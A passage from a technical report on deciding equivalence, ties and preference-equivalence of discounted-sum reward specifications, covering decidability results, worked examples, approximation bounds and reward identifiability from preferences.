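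Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, traces this method to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. Wen-Guey Tzeng published an explicit polynomial-time algorithm in 1992, and later versions reduced its running time from the fourth power of the number of entries to the third. With 51 entries and ten letters, the faster version takes about 1.3 million arithmetic operations. If two specifications differ on any finite trajectory, the shortest such trajectory has fewer steps than the list has entries, which means at most 50 steps for specifications with 20 and 30 states.

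*On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013) gives a randomized method that can be faster still. It chooses a random whole number for each letter at each position, multiplies the difference on each trajectory by the numbers for its letters, and adds up the results for all trajectories of the same length. A few matrix multiplications give this sum without listing the trajectories. The sum is always 0 if the specifications are equal, and is very likely to be nonzero for some length if they differ. If the sum is nonzero, the method can find a differing trajectory letter by letter. In the example with 51 entries, it needs only about 50,000 operations because the matrices are mostly zeros.

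### An example with alternating factors

Suppose A has factors 2, 3, 2, 3, … and B has factors 3, 2, 3, 2, …. Counting from step 0, A gives 1 for a at every step, while B gives 1 for a at even steps and 3/2 at odd steps. Both give 0 for b. Each specification has two states, which record whether the next step is even or odd. The list has five entries, and they are the same whichever actions the agent takes:

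| After | A, even | A, odd | B, even | B, odd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One step | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two steps | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

At step 1, for instance, the action a adds 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 to A's total and 3/2 × 1/3 = 1/2 to B's. The list after two steps is 1/6 times the initial one, so the search ends with two stored lists. The difference is 0 in both, so the specifications are equal on every finite trajectory. Every step continues to affect the value, unlike in the case of different constant factors.

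If B gave 1 for a at odd steps too, the difference after a, a would be 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the search would find a counterexample of length two.

### Infinite trajectories and ambiguous specifications

Since specifications can agree on all infinite trajectories but not on finite ones, infinite trajectories need their own test. Choose any letter, say a. For each state q of A, let V(q) be the value of a, a, a, … from that state, and define the same numbers for B. If the prefix u leads A to q, then

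A(u followed by a forever) = A(u) + V(q)/ρ(u).

This is also a linear function of the list, so we can run the same search, but test this combination of entries for both specifications instead of the plain difference. If the combination is always 0, A and B agree on every trajectory that ends by repeating a forever. They must then agree on every infinite trajectory w, because if we replace everything after the first n steps of w with a's, the values under A and B approach A(w) and B(w) as n grows.

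For instance, let A give 1 at every step with factor 2, and let B give 4/3 at every step with factor 3. Both are worth 2 from any point onwards. After one step the totals are 1 and 4/3, so the finite test fails. The infinite test also counts the discounted value of the remaining steps, which gives 1 + 2/2 = 2 for A and 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 for B. Both totals are still 2 after any number of steps.

If the specifications are ambiguous but both tidy, we first make each one deterministic under its own rule, then run the search. The deterministic versions can be exponentially large, but we can recompute parts of them on demand instead of storing them. Kiefer shows that equality of weighted automata is in NC, a class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. According to Kiefer and colleagues, such problems need memory that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. The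 logarithm of an exponential size is polynomial, so the whole check needs only polynomial memory. Equality for tidy specifications with different rules is therefore PSPACE-complete, as it is with a shared rule.

These results may have a published precedent. *Regular Functions, Cost Register Automata, and Generalized Min-Cost Problems* (2011) studies deterministic machines that store costs in registers, including discounted costs updated by scaling and addition, and gives algorithms for checking whether two such machines are equivalent.

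### Whether two specifications ever tie

The equality problem is to decide whether A(w) = B(w) for every trajectory w, and the tie problem is to decide whether this holds for at least one non-empty finite trajectory. Linear algebra works for equality because if the difference is 0 in all the stored lists, it is 0 in all their combinations. It doesn't help with the tie problem, because some reachable combination may give 0 even if the difference is nonzero in the stored lists.

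No algorithm solves the tie problem for different discount rules, even if both specifications are deterministic and have only one state. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. In this problem, we get a numbered set of pairs of non-empty strings. We have to decide whether there is a sequence of numbers, with repeats allowed, for which joining the first strings of the pairs produces the same text as joining the second strings.

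To turn it into a tie problem, we let each action stand for one pair. We write the letter a as the digit 1 and b as the digit 2, and read each string as the digits after the point in a base-3 number. When the agent chooses a pair, A's reward is the number for the pair's first string, and its discount factor is 3 to the power of minus that string's length. This discounting shifts the next string's digits to the right, so they directly follow the digits already there. B is defined the same way, using the second strings.

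Take the pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b):

| Action | Reward in A | Factor in A | Reward in B | Factor in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, for (a, ab) | 1/3 | 3 | 5/9 | 9 |
| 2, for (bb, b) | 8/9 | 9 | 2/3 | 3 |

For example, ab becomes 0.12 in base 3, which is 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9. The trajectory 1, 2 has the values

A: 1/3 + (8/9)/3 = 17/27

B: 5/9 + (2/3)/9 = 17/27

Both values are 0.122 in base 3, because a followed by bb and ab followed by b are the same string, abb. In the other order, the strings are bba and bab, and their values are 25/27 and 23/27.

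Since no string contains the digit 0, different strings give different numbers. So A and B tie on a trajectory exactly when that trajectory solves the Post correspondence problem, and an algorithm that decides whether a tie exists would also decide whether a solution exists. But checking whether A and B are equal takes one step, because action 1 alone is worth 1/3 under A and 5/9 under B.

The difficulty comes from the different discounting rules. A finite trajectory is a tie if some state of A and some state of B both have gap 0. If two tidy specifications share a rule, Boker and Hefetz's procedure for exact values finds ties in polynomial space. In *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Boker, Henzinger and Otop solve the finite exact-value problem for functional automata with any constant rational factor, so ties between two deterministic specifications that both use γ = 0.99 are also decidable.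 The reduction also fails when each specification has a different constant factor, because all of the first strings would need one length and all of the second strings another, and the joined texts could never match.

### Why ties leave containment open

The tie problem can be used to prove that containment is undecidable for weighted automata over the rationals in general, but this proof doesn't carry over to reward specifications. Kiefer gives a construction that multiplies the values of two weighted automata, so some automaton computes (A(w) − B(w))². Its value is above 0 on every non-empty trajectory exactly when A and B never tie, so no algorithm can decide whether such an automaton is always above 0. The amount by which the square changes at each step depends on the running totals of A and B. A finite automaton can't store these totals, so the argument doesn't give us a pair of reward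 specifications to compare. The pair in the example doesn't help either. A is below B on action 1 and above it on action 2, so containment fails in both directions whether or not the Post problem has a solution.

A result comes closer for probabilistic automata, which choose their transitions at random and assign each trajectory the probability of accepting it. *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2018) proves that containment is undecidable even if the number of accepting runs grows only linearly with the length of the trajectory. A deterministic reward specification written as a weighted automaton has the same linear growth, because it has one run for each step whose reward is added to the total. But a reward stays fixed once it has been added, whereas the automata in the paper keep multiplying probabilities after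 a run has branched off, and the proof uses this to compare successive counter values.

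## Discount factors close to 1, such as 0.99

The gap procedure for ambiguous specifications requires 1/γ to be a whole number, which limits γ to at most 1/2. Reinforcement learning usually uses values between 0.9 and 1. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight at γ = 0.99, but only 0.1% at γ = 1/2, so rewards beyond the next few steps would have little effect on a robot trained with γ = 1/2.

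Deterministic specifications are unaffected. The propagation test, the discounted game and the linear-algebra method all work for any rational factor above 1, including 100/99.

If A is ambiguous and B is deterministic, we can still check exactly whether they are equal on infinite trajectories. With a shared factor, the earlier method based on tight runs becomes simpler. We compute the smallest possible total of A's rewards minus B's from every product state. If this total is not 0 at the start, A and B differ. Otherwise, we delete every transition that doesn't attain the smallest total. A and B are then equal exactly when the remaining transitions allow a run on every trajectory.

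The difficult case for equality is therefore a pair of ambiguous specifications, for example when someone shortens an ambiguous rulebook without resolving its ambiguities.

### Gaps that never repeat

The gaps between runs are all multiples of one fixed fraction when the factors are whole numbers, but they can become finer at every step when λ = 3/2.

Boker and Henzinger show this with an automaton like the earlier one whose letters are numbers. Here the letters are −3, −2, 0 and 2, and the score is again the lower of two runs, one that computes the discounted sum and one that always gives 0. The trajectory starts with 2, then continues with −2 whenever the gap is at least 2 and with 0 otherwise:

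| Letter | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of the summing run | 3 | 3/2 | 9/4 | 3/8 | 9/16 | 27/32 | 81/64 |

From 3/2 onwards, every gap is an odd number divided by a power of 2. Subtracting 0 or 2 leaves the numerator odd, and multiplying by 3/2 then doubles the denominator, so no gap can occur twice.

We can't discard any of these gaps either, because none is above 3 and the summing run can still become the lowest. If the letter −3 follows forever, the final value is (g − 9)/ρ, where g is the current gap and ρ is the product of the factors so far. If 0 follows forever, the final value is 0. These two values differ by g − 9 when measured from the present. A deterministic automaton with the same factor has only one such difference per state, so it would need a separate state for every gap.

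Boker and Henzinger construct an automaton of this kind for every rational factor that is not a whole number, and prove that it has no deterministic equivalent with any constant factor. Whole numbers are therefore exactly the rational factors for which every ambiguous specification has a deterministic equivalent. With λ = 100/99, the denominator can grow by a factor of 99 at each step, reaching 20 digits after ten steps.

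Many individual specifications with γ = 0.99 may still have a deterministic version. If the procedure ends, its result is correct for any factor, provided the cut-off for gaps is raised from 2T to T/(1 − γ), which is 100T here. In the earlier one-letter automaton, for example, a either has reward 4 or moves to a state where it has reward 1. With λ = 100/99, the deterministic rewards are 4, 199/99, 1, 1, …. The gap of the run that stays in the first state passes the cut-off of 400 after 86 steps, and the procedure ends.

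It is not known whether an algorithm can recognise the specifications for which this works. Almagor and Dafni (2023), in *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable*, attribute this gap to "number-theoretic difficulties" and consider progress unlikely without breakthroughs in number theory.

Almagor and Dafni's theorem concerns whole-number factors and automata whose runs can get stuck, which the report has so far excluded. A run gets stuck when a later observation rules out its reading. In their example, each a costs 2, or the automaton can switch, at a one-time cost of 3, to reading all later a's at no cost, but then it can't read b. With λ = 2, switching is better on a long series of a's, since staying costs almost 4. But if b follows, only the run that stayed can continue, however large the gap between the two runs has become. A deterministic version would have to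 remember that growing gap, so none exists. With λ = 3, staying always costs less than 3, so the automaton never needs to switch. Almagor and Dafni prove that an algorithm using at most exponential memory can decide whether a deterministic version exists. Designers can avoid the question by giving a ruled-out reading a large positive reward instead of ending its run, although late in a trajectory discounting may make that reward too small to exclude the reading.

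### Hitting a target exactly

The lack of a deterministic version doesn't by itself make comparison undecidable. The more fundamental obstacle is the target discounted-sum problem, which is to decide whether some infinite sequence of rewards from a finite list has a discounted total of exactly t. Jean-François Raskin first raised it while analysing discounted-sum automata.

If there are two rewards, we can shift and rescale them to 0 and 1. The problem is then to write a number in base 1/γ using only the digits 0 and 1. In base 5/2, for example, the first digit after the point has place value 2/5, the second 4/25, and so on.

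To find the digits, we start with the target and multiply by 5/2 at each step. If the result is at least 1, the digit is 1 and we subtract 1. Otherwise the digit is 0. The search fails if the remaining amount ever exceeds 2/3, because the remaining digits add up to only 2/3 if they are all 1.

For the target 10/21, the first step gives 25/21, so the digit is 1 and 4/21 remains. The second step gives 10/21 again, so the digit is 0 and the digits 1, 0 repeat forever. For the target 1/2, the remaining amounts are 1/4, 5/8, 9/16, 13/32, 1/64 and so on. The denominator doubles each time, so the amount never repeats. After 12 steps it is about 0.787, and the search fails.

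A search could also go on forever without failing or repeating. The target would then have a solution, but we would never find out. In the 2025 paper, Boker and Henzinger note that even in base 5/2, nobody knows whether any fraction leads to such a search.

The problem of deciding whether any sequence has total t also reduces to a question about an ambiguous specification. One run has rewards that add up to x, the sequence's total minus t, and the other has the same rewards with opposite signs, so its total is −x. The specification's value is the lower of the two, −|x|, which is 0 if the sequence hits t and negative otherwise. The specification is therefore strictly below 0 on every infinite trajectory exactly when no sequence hits t. An algorithm for strict comparison would have to solve this target problem, even if the second specification always gives 0.

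This reduction covers strict comparison, not equality, but the same obstacle applies to equality. A finite prefix settles a comparison once the difference is too large for later rewards to make up. Only an exact tie is never settled this way, and when two specifications are equal, every trajectory is a tie. Boker and Henzinger also prove a partial converse: if no sequence of an automaton's weights has a total of exactly t, an algorithm can decide whether all the automaton's values are below t.

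For γ of at least 1/2, the target problem itself is easy, because every number between the smallest and largest possible totals has a solution. The hard problem can still arise at γ = 0.99, because a specification can restrict which reward sequences are possible. Suppose the reward can be 0 or 1 at every 69th step and must be 0 at all other steps. The discount from one of these 69th steps to the next is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.4998. This is just below 1/2, so the target problem is hard again, and some numbers between the smallest and largest totals have no solution.

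### What the recent papers solve

*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025), a corrected and extended version of a 2015 paper, solves several special cases. The most useful for reward specifications is the finite version, in which the sequence must end with a remaining amount of exactly 0. With λ = 3/2 and whole-number rewards, an amount with an odd numerator and an even denominator can never reach 0, because its denominator only grows. Ruling out such amounts leaves finitely many to explore. The same method can be used to decide whether an infinite solution exists that eventually repeats, and to solve the whole problem if γ is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

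The earlier method for the deterministic case could not decide whether A is strictly above B on every finite trajectory when the factor is, for example, 3/2. Boker and Henzinger show that this is decidable with polynomial memory for any constant rational factor that A and B share.

A related limit applies to finite automata that compare a total with a threshold. Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi proved in 2022 that such automata exist for every rational threshold only if the factor is a whole number. In their August 2026 paper on categorizer automata, Bertrand and colleagues say it is an open problem which thresholds work for other factors.

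A month later, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) solved the probabilistic version of the target problem. If a finite Markov chain (a random process with finitely many states) generates the rewards, their algorithm computes the exact probability that the total is t. Their main step is to prove that the troublesome solutions, whose remaining amounts never repeat, have total probability 0, so the algorithm can ignore them and track finitely many amounts. With γ = 0.99, whole-number rewards from −10 to 10 and a target with one decimal place, it has about two million amounts to track.

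With γ = 2/3, rewards 0 and 1, and a target of 3/2, some infinite sequence of rewards has a discounted sum equal to the target, but no sequence that eventually repeats does. An agent with unlimited memory can follow such a sequence and hit the target with certainty. Bertrand and colleagues show that an agent with finite memory does so with probability 0, even if it randomizes.

Their result lets us compute the probability that a trajectory has the same value under two deterministic specifications with the same discount factor. We can do this for a fixed policy and an environment with finitely many states, because the differences between the two rewards are then the output of a Markov chain. If the combined process can get from every state to every other, the probability is 0 unless the specifications agree on every trajectory that can occur.

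The original problem, without probabilities, was still open in September 2026. No known method can therefore decide in general whether two ambiguous specifications with γ = 0.99 are exactly equal, but there are several workarounds.

### Ambiguity that doesn't affect the score

In a functional specification, all runs on a trajectory have the same value. Suppose we can't tell from a log whether a robot delivered a parcel at this step or the next. If the first reading gives a reward of 0.99 now and the second gives a reward of 1 at the next step, both have a discounted value of 0.99, so we don't need to find out which one is correct.

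Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin had already shown that ordinary containment, and therefore equality, is decidable in polynomial time for functional automata on finite trajectories. For infinite trajectories, the propagation test works if no run can get stuck. We run A and B side by side as before, but include every pair of runs on the same trajectory. All of A's runs on a trajectory have the same value, as do all of B's, so the difference is the same for every pair and the earlier proof applies unchanged.

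We can also use the test to check whether a specification is functional, by comparing it with a copy of itself. In the parcel example, one copy follows the first reading and the other follows the second. The difference of 0.99 at the first step gives the constant (100/99) × (0 − 0.99) = −1. At the next step the difference is −1, which brings the constant back to 0. In the corridor example, waiting is worth 0 under one reading and −1 under the other, so the test fails.

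### Pisot numbers

Some irrational discount factors are as well behaved as integers. A real number above 1 is a Pisot number if it solves a polynomial equation with integer coefficients and leading coefficient 1, and all other solutions of the lowest-degree such equation have absolute value below 1. The golden ratio φ, about 1.618, is a Pisot number because it solves x² = x + 1, whose other solution is about −0.618.

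With λ = φ and integer rewards, every gap has the form a + bφ for integers a and b, because φ² can always be replaced by φ + 1. This alone allows infinitely many gaps. But if we replace φ by −0.618 in the formula for a gap, old reward differences shrink instead of growing, so a − 0.618b stays bounded too. Only finitely many pairs (a, b) keep both a + bφ and a − 0.618b within their bounds, so the gap procedure ends.

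Boker (2024), in *Discounted-Sum Automata with Real-Valued Discount Factors*, proves that if every ambiguous automaton in a class with a fixed discount factor λ has a deterministic equivalent in that class, λ must be a Pisot number. The weights in such a class must also be numbers formed from λ and fractions by ordinary arithmetic.

The smallest Pisot number is about 1.325, the real solution of x³ = x + 1, so the largest discount factor whose reciprocal is a Pisot number is about 0.755. At that factor, a reward loses half its weight in about two and a half steps, compared with 69 steps at γ = 0.99. The only rational Pisot numbers are the integers from 2 upwards, so Boker's theorem is consistent with the earlier one for rational factors.

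### Discounting in blocks

Designers who are free to choose the discount rule can keep both a long horizon and whole-number factors by halving the weight of rewards once every 69 steps and not discounting in between. Boker and Hefetz require every factor to be at least 2, but their argument extends to this rule. All gaps are still multiples of one fixed fraction, because multiplying by 1 or 2 creates no new denominators. Later rewards can make up a difference of at most

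69T + 69T/2 + 69T/4 + … = 138T,

so there are still finitely many gaps to store. The automaton also has to count its position in the 69-step cycle. Equality between two ambiguous specifications with this rule is therefore decidable exactly.

For the first few blocks, this rule gives a reward at least as much weight as γ = 0.99 does, but less than twice as much. However, it gives an agent no reason to hurry within a block and a strong reason to finish just before the block ends. This might suit a robot that works in fixed shifts, but not one that should always finish as soon as possible.

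### Rounding the gaps

If the discounting has to stay at 0.99, we can approximate an ambiguous specification by a deterministic one. The most direct method is to compute the exact values for all prefixes up to some length and replace the rest by an average. Boker and Henzinger bound the error by

T·γˡ/(2(1 − γ)),

where l is the length of the prefixes. For γ = 0.99 and T = 1, an error of at most 0.01 requires l = 848. With two actions, there are about 10²⁵⁵ such prefixes.

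Their better method is to run the gap procedure and round every gap to a fixed grid. This may look unsafe, since an infinite trajectory needs infinitely many roundings. But discounting applies to the rounding errors too. If each rounding changes a gap by at most r, the total error is at most

r/λ + r/λ² + r/λ³ + … = r/(λ − 1),

which is 99r for γ = 0.99. Rounding to multiples of 0.0002 gives r = 0.0001, and the approximate values are within 0.01 of the exact ones on every trajectory.

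For T = 1, we can forget gaps above 101, which leaves about 505,000 possible values per gap. In a two-state specification, one gap is always 0, so the deterministic version has at most about a million states. For a ten-state specification, the same bound is about 10⁵² states, although far fewer may be reachable.

No method can avoid this growth in general. For γ = 64/65, or about 0.985, Boker and Henzinger's lower bound gives an ambiguous automaton with 65 states for which every deterministic approximation within 1/12 needs at least 2⁶⁴ states. The approximation is this large because of the number of ambiguous states. Moving γ closer to 1 has a much smaller effect, because for a fixed number of states the bound grows only as a power of 1/(1 − γ).

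### What an approximate check can certify

To compare two ambiguous specifications with a tolerance of ε, Boker and Henzinger approximate each one to within ε/4. They subtract one deterministic version from the other and use linear programming to find the largest difference. For equality, we do this in both directions and compare the larger result with ε/2:

| Largest difference between the approximations | Conclusion about A and B |
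|---|---|
| Above ε/2 | They differ on some trajectory |
| At most ε/2 | They differ by at most ε on every trajectory |

The first conclusion holds because the two approximations can create a difference of at most ε/4 + ε/4 = ε/2 between equal specifications. This conclusion also comes with a trajectory on which A and B themselves differ. The second holds because the true difference can exceed the approximate one by at most ε/2.

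If the true largest difference is between 0 and ε, the test may return either result, and both are correct. Deciding exactly whether B is ever more than ε above A would be as hard as exact comparison. Adding ε(1 − γ) to each of B's rewards raises B's value by ε on every infinite trajectory, so applying such a test to the modified B would decide whether the original B is ever above A.

We can repeat the check with smaller and smaller tolerances ε. If A and B differ, the check will detect this once ε is below their largest difference. If they are equal, it will confirm that they agree within each ε we try, but it will never prove that they are equal.

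The amount of computation required limits how small ε can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, totals at γ = 0.99 lie between 0 and 100, so ε = 1 is 1% of the range. Each specification then needs an approximation within 0.25. If each specification has two states, this gives about 40,000 deterministic states per specification and at most 1.6 billion pairs. With ε = 0.01, the bound rises to about 16 trillion pairs.

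If a check with tolerance ε passes, an agent optimal for one specification still loses at most 2ε under the other. The check also covers more of the trajectory than it would at γ = 1/2, where the collision penalty of 1,000 from the earlier example is worth less than 1 after ten steps, so a check with ε = 1 could miss it from then on. At γ = 0.99, the penalty takes 688 steps to fall below 1.

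## Two specifications that rank trajectories alike but value them differently

The checks so far compare the values that two specifications give to the same trajectory. Two specifications that fail these checks may still rank all trajectories in the same order. If they do, and the environment is deterministic, an agent that is optimal for one is also optimal for the other.

### Two specifications with the same ranking

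Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and both specifications give reward 0 for action 0 and reward 1 for action 1. Specification A always has factor 3. Specification B has factor 2 after action 0 and factor 3 after action 1. The specifications are not equivalent, because the trajectory 0 1 0 0 0 … has value 1/3 under A and 1/2 under B.

Both nevertheless rank infinite trajectories lexicographically. The better of two trajectories is the one that takes action 1 at the first step where they differ.

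To prove this, we first find the largest possible total, V. Under both specifications it is 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 3/2, from choosing 1 forever. Starting with 0 can't be optimal, since it pays nothing and divides everything after it. Now take two trajectories that differ for the first time at some step. Up to that step they have the same rewards and the same discounting, so only the rest matters:

- The trajectory with action 1 gets at least 1 from this step on.
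- The trajectory with action 0 gets at most V/3 = 1/2 under A, and at most V/2 = 3/4 under B.

Action 1 therefore gives the higher value under both specifications, whatever follows. The same holds for finite trajectories, because adding 0s to the end of one doesn't change its value.

The argument works for any factors λ₀ and λ₁ with 1/λ₀ + 1/λ₁ < 1, which includes every pair of whole numbers greater than 1 except 2 and 2. When both factors are 2, 0 1 1 1 … and 1 0 0 0 … both have value 1, just as 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number in binary.

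Number theorists study the same sums as a way of writing numbers in which the base depends on the digit. *Expansions in multiple bases over general alphabets* (2021) extends the lexicographic theory of ordinary expansions to this case. *Unique double base expansions* (2022) proves that the two digits affect the sum only through a scale and a constant, except in a special case where every sum is the same. For a specification with one state and two actions, the rewards can therefore affect lottery preferences only by reversing or removing them.

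If B gave a reward of 5 for action 0 and 7 for action 1, every value would be 10 plus a third of the original, so the lottery preferences would stay the same. If the rewards were 5 and 6, every value would be 10 minus two thirds of the original, so all preferences would reverse. Action 1 would still give the larger reward, but the heavier discounting after it would lower the value by more than the extra reward raised it.

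### A gamble that separates them

A and B have different lottery preferences. If they had the same ones, B(w) would equal c·A(w) + d for some constants c and d. The trajectory 0 0 0 … is worth 0 under both, so d = 0. The trajectory 1 0 0 … is worth 1 under both, so c = 1. A and B would then give every trajectory the same value, but they give 0 1 0 0 … different values.

To see the effect on behaviour, suppose 1 means that a robot delivers its only parcel at that step. The robot can try a shortcut, which has a 40% chance of delivering the parcel immediately and a 60% chance of losing it, or take the normal route, which is certain to deliver it one step later.

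| Choice | Trajectories | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 0 0 … with probability 40%, otherwise 0 0 0 … | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Normal route | 0 1 0 0 … | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Whenever the shortcut's chance of success is between 1/3 and 1/2, an agent trained on A should take the shortcut, and one trained on B should take the normal route.

Using the wrong specification can lose almost all the value. Constant factors of 1,000 and 3 rank trajectories alike. With factor 1,000, a delivery one step later is worth only 0.001, so the agent prefers a shortcut with a 0.2% chance of success. With factor 3, that shortcut is worth 0.002, while the later delivery is worth 0.33. When outcomes are uncertain, the same ranking doesn't guarantee a bound on the loss like the earlier 2ε.

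### What preferences reveal about a reward function

Skalse and colleagues ask the reverse question: if we know someone's preferences perfectly, how much do we know about the reward function behind them? They assume a fixed environment and a constant γ. For infinite trajectories that start in an initial state, their theorems give these answers:

| What we know | What can still vary in the reward function |
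|---|---|
| The value of every trajectory | Potential shaping with potential 0 at all initial states |
| How often a noisy judge prefers each trajectory to each other one | Potential shaping with any equal potential at all initial states |
| All preferences between lotteries | The same shaping, and multiplication by a positive constant |
| The noise-free ranking of trajectories | At least as much as for lotteries, and sometimes more |

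In every row, the rewards of unreachable transitions can vary too. All initial states must have the same potential because shaping subtracts the initial state's potential from the trajectory's value. Muslimani and colleagues prove that if these potentials differ, shaping can reverse a preference between two distributions. For instance, if a trajectory from state s is worth 3 and one from state t is worth 2, potentials of 5 at s and 0 at t change the values to −2 and 2.

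It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than noise-free ones. In the model that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the judge makes more mistakes when two values are closer together. The probability of preferring v to w is

exp(βG(v)) / (exp(βG(v)) + exp(βG(w))),

where G is the trajectory's value and β sets how reliable the judge is. The error rate thus reveals the size of the difference as well as its direction. With β = 1, a judge who follows A prefers 0 1 0 0 … to 0 0 0 … about 58% of the time, while one who follows B does so about 62% of the time. A perfect judge prefers it every time under both, so no number of perfect comparisons can tell A from B.

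This advantage is fragile. Reliably separating 58% from 62% takes on the order of a thousand comparisons of this one pair, and Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, a judge who errs 10% of the time regardless of the size of the difference reveals only the order.

People reveal more about the rewards if they can also compare finite fragments of trajectories. Noisy comparisons then determine the reward of every possible transition, because a single step can be compared with an empty fragment, which is worth 0. For noise-free rankings of fragments, Skalse and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes the ranking. They also prove that any change that preserves the ranking must keep the rewards of possible transitions in the same order, with the same ones equal to 0.

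Environments exist at both limits. If one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 1 + γ, taking the second once is worth as much as taking the first twice. Only multiplying both rewards by the same constant preserves that tie. At the other limit, if a single positive reward is followed by zeros forever, replacing that reward with any other positive one leaves the ranking unchanged.

### When the ranking determines the rewards

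For full trajectories, Skalse and colleagues give only a lower limit on what can vary without changing the ranking, and they list the exact answer as future work. A follow-up, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), is about inferring rewards from an agent's policy. No one seems to have published an exact answer for the noise-free ranking of full trajectories.

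With strong discounting, many different rewards can produce the same ranking. Suppose there is one state, γ = 0.1, and three actions x, y and z that give rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Once two trajectories differ, later rewards can offset at most 2 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.22 of that difference, which is at least 1, so the first difference determines which trajectory is better. If z gives a reward of 5 instead, later rewards can offset about 0.56, which is still less than 1, so the ranking stays the same.

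At γ = 0.99, the same edit changes the ranking. Taking y three times and then x forever is worth 2.97, which is more than taking z once and then x forever if z's reward is 2, but less if z's reward is 5.

For specifications with one state and γ at least 1/2, the ranking of trajectories determines everything that preferences over lotteries determine. This follows from the earlier fact that, for such a γ, sums of selected powers of γ reach every number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ).

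Let A and B have one state each and constant discount factors γ and γ′, with γ at least 1/2. Suppose they rank trajectories the same way and neither values all trajectories equally. Let x be the action with the lowest reward in A and z the action with the highest. Repeating x forever gives A's worst trajectory, so it is also B's worst, and x has the lowest reward in B too. Likewise, z has the highest reward in both. We can change the unit and zero point of each specification so that x has reward 0 and z has reward 1 in both.

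**The discount factors are equal.** Since γ is at least 1/2, we can write 1 as a sum of selected powers γⁱ with i ≥ 1. The trajectory with z at those steps i and x elsewhere therefore ties with z x x x … under A. It must also tie under B, so the same powers of γ′ add up to 1. Their sum increases with γ′, so γ′ = γ.

**The rewards are equal.** Let y be another action, with reward r under A. Some trajectory made only of x's and z's is worth exactly r under A, so it ties with y x x x …. The first trajectory is also worth r under B, and the tie must hold there too, so y has reward r under B.

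Skalse and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether there is an environment where scaling is the only order-preserving and zero-preserving edit that never changes the ranking of full trajectories. By this argument, one such environment has a single state, γ ≥ 1/2, and three different rewards, one of them 0.

The argument holds only if the agent can choose any action at any step. The driving example had just three trajectories, with no ties between them, so their ranking does little to constrain the size of the crash penalty at any γ.

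### Testing for the same lottery preferences

Equivalence checks can also test lottery preferences. As shown earlier, two specifications have the same lottery preferences exactly when A(w) = c·B(w) + d for every trajectory w, with c positive. (If both give every trajectory the same value, any positive c works.) Two trajectories are enough to find c and d, so we can test for this in three steps:

1. Find trajectories u and v that B values differently. If there are none, A must also give every trajectory the same value.
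2. Compute c = (A(u) − A(v))/(B(u) − B(v)) and d = A(u) − c·B(u). If c is 0 or negative, the lottery preferences differ.
3. Build a specification for c·B + d, and check whether it is equivalent to A.

Finally, we multiply all of B's rewards by c. Boker and Hefetz prove that this multiplies every value by c. We then add d to the reward of the first step. If the automaton can return to its initial state, we start from a copy of that state so that d is added only once. This also works for ambiguous specifications, because the lowest run stays lowest when c is positive, and d shifts every run equally.

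As an example, let B be the earlier specification that pays 1 for a and 0 for b, with factor 2 after a and factor 3 after b. Let A have the same factors and these rewards:

| State of A | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 | 5 |
| After a | −4 | −12 |
| After b | 8 | 0 |

The trajectory a a a … is worth 13 − 2 − 1 − 1/2 − … = 9 under A and 2 under B, while b b b … is worth 5 under A and 0 under B. So c = (9 − 5)/(2 − 0) = 2 and d = 5. The specification 2B + 5 gives a reward of 7 for a or 5 for b at the first step, then 2 for each a and 0 for each b. The propagation test compares it with A, assigns 12 to the state after a and 0 to the state after b, and finds no conflict. A and B therefore have the same lottery preferences, although hardly any of their rewards look alike.

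For the lexicographic pair, we can choose 0 0 0 … and 1 0 0 …, which give c = 1 and d = 0. The equivalence check then fails on 0 1 0 0 ….

If B is deterministic, solving the discounted game gives B's lowest-valued and highest-valued trajectories, which can serve as u and v. Each is a short path into a loop, so c and d have a manageable number of digits. The complete test then takes polynomial time for any rational factors, including 100/99. It also works if the discount rules differ, with the linear-algebra method used to check equivalence.

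If B is ambiguous but tidy, we can compute the value of a a a … and check whether B is equivalent to a specification that gives every trajectory this value. Boker and Hefetz build such a constant specification by assigning the whole value as reward at the first step and 0 afterwards. If the two are not equivalent, the counterexample is the second trajectory. It can be exponentially long, so c and d may have exponentially many digits. The test may therefore need more than polynomial memory, but it always gives an answer.

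Conversely, testing lottery preferences is at least as hard as testing equivalence. To test whether A and B are equivalent, we can add two new actions to both. A trajectory is worth 0 if it starts with the first new action and 1 if it starts with the second. After the first step, the new actions behave like copies of an old one. The extended specifications can have the same lottery preferences only if d = 0 and c = 1, so they have the same preferences exactly when A and B are equivalent.

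It is therefore undecidable whether two ambiguous specifications with unrestricted discounting give the same preferences over lotteries. If both specifications have γ = 0.99, an algorithm for this question would also solve the equivalence problem, which is still open. In that case, an approximate comparison of A with c·B + d still gives the earlier guarantee of 2ε.

### Comparator automata

If the two specifications pass the lottery test, they also rank trajectories the same way. If they fail, we need another method to compare their rankings, because a ranking involves two trajectories at a time.

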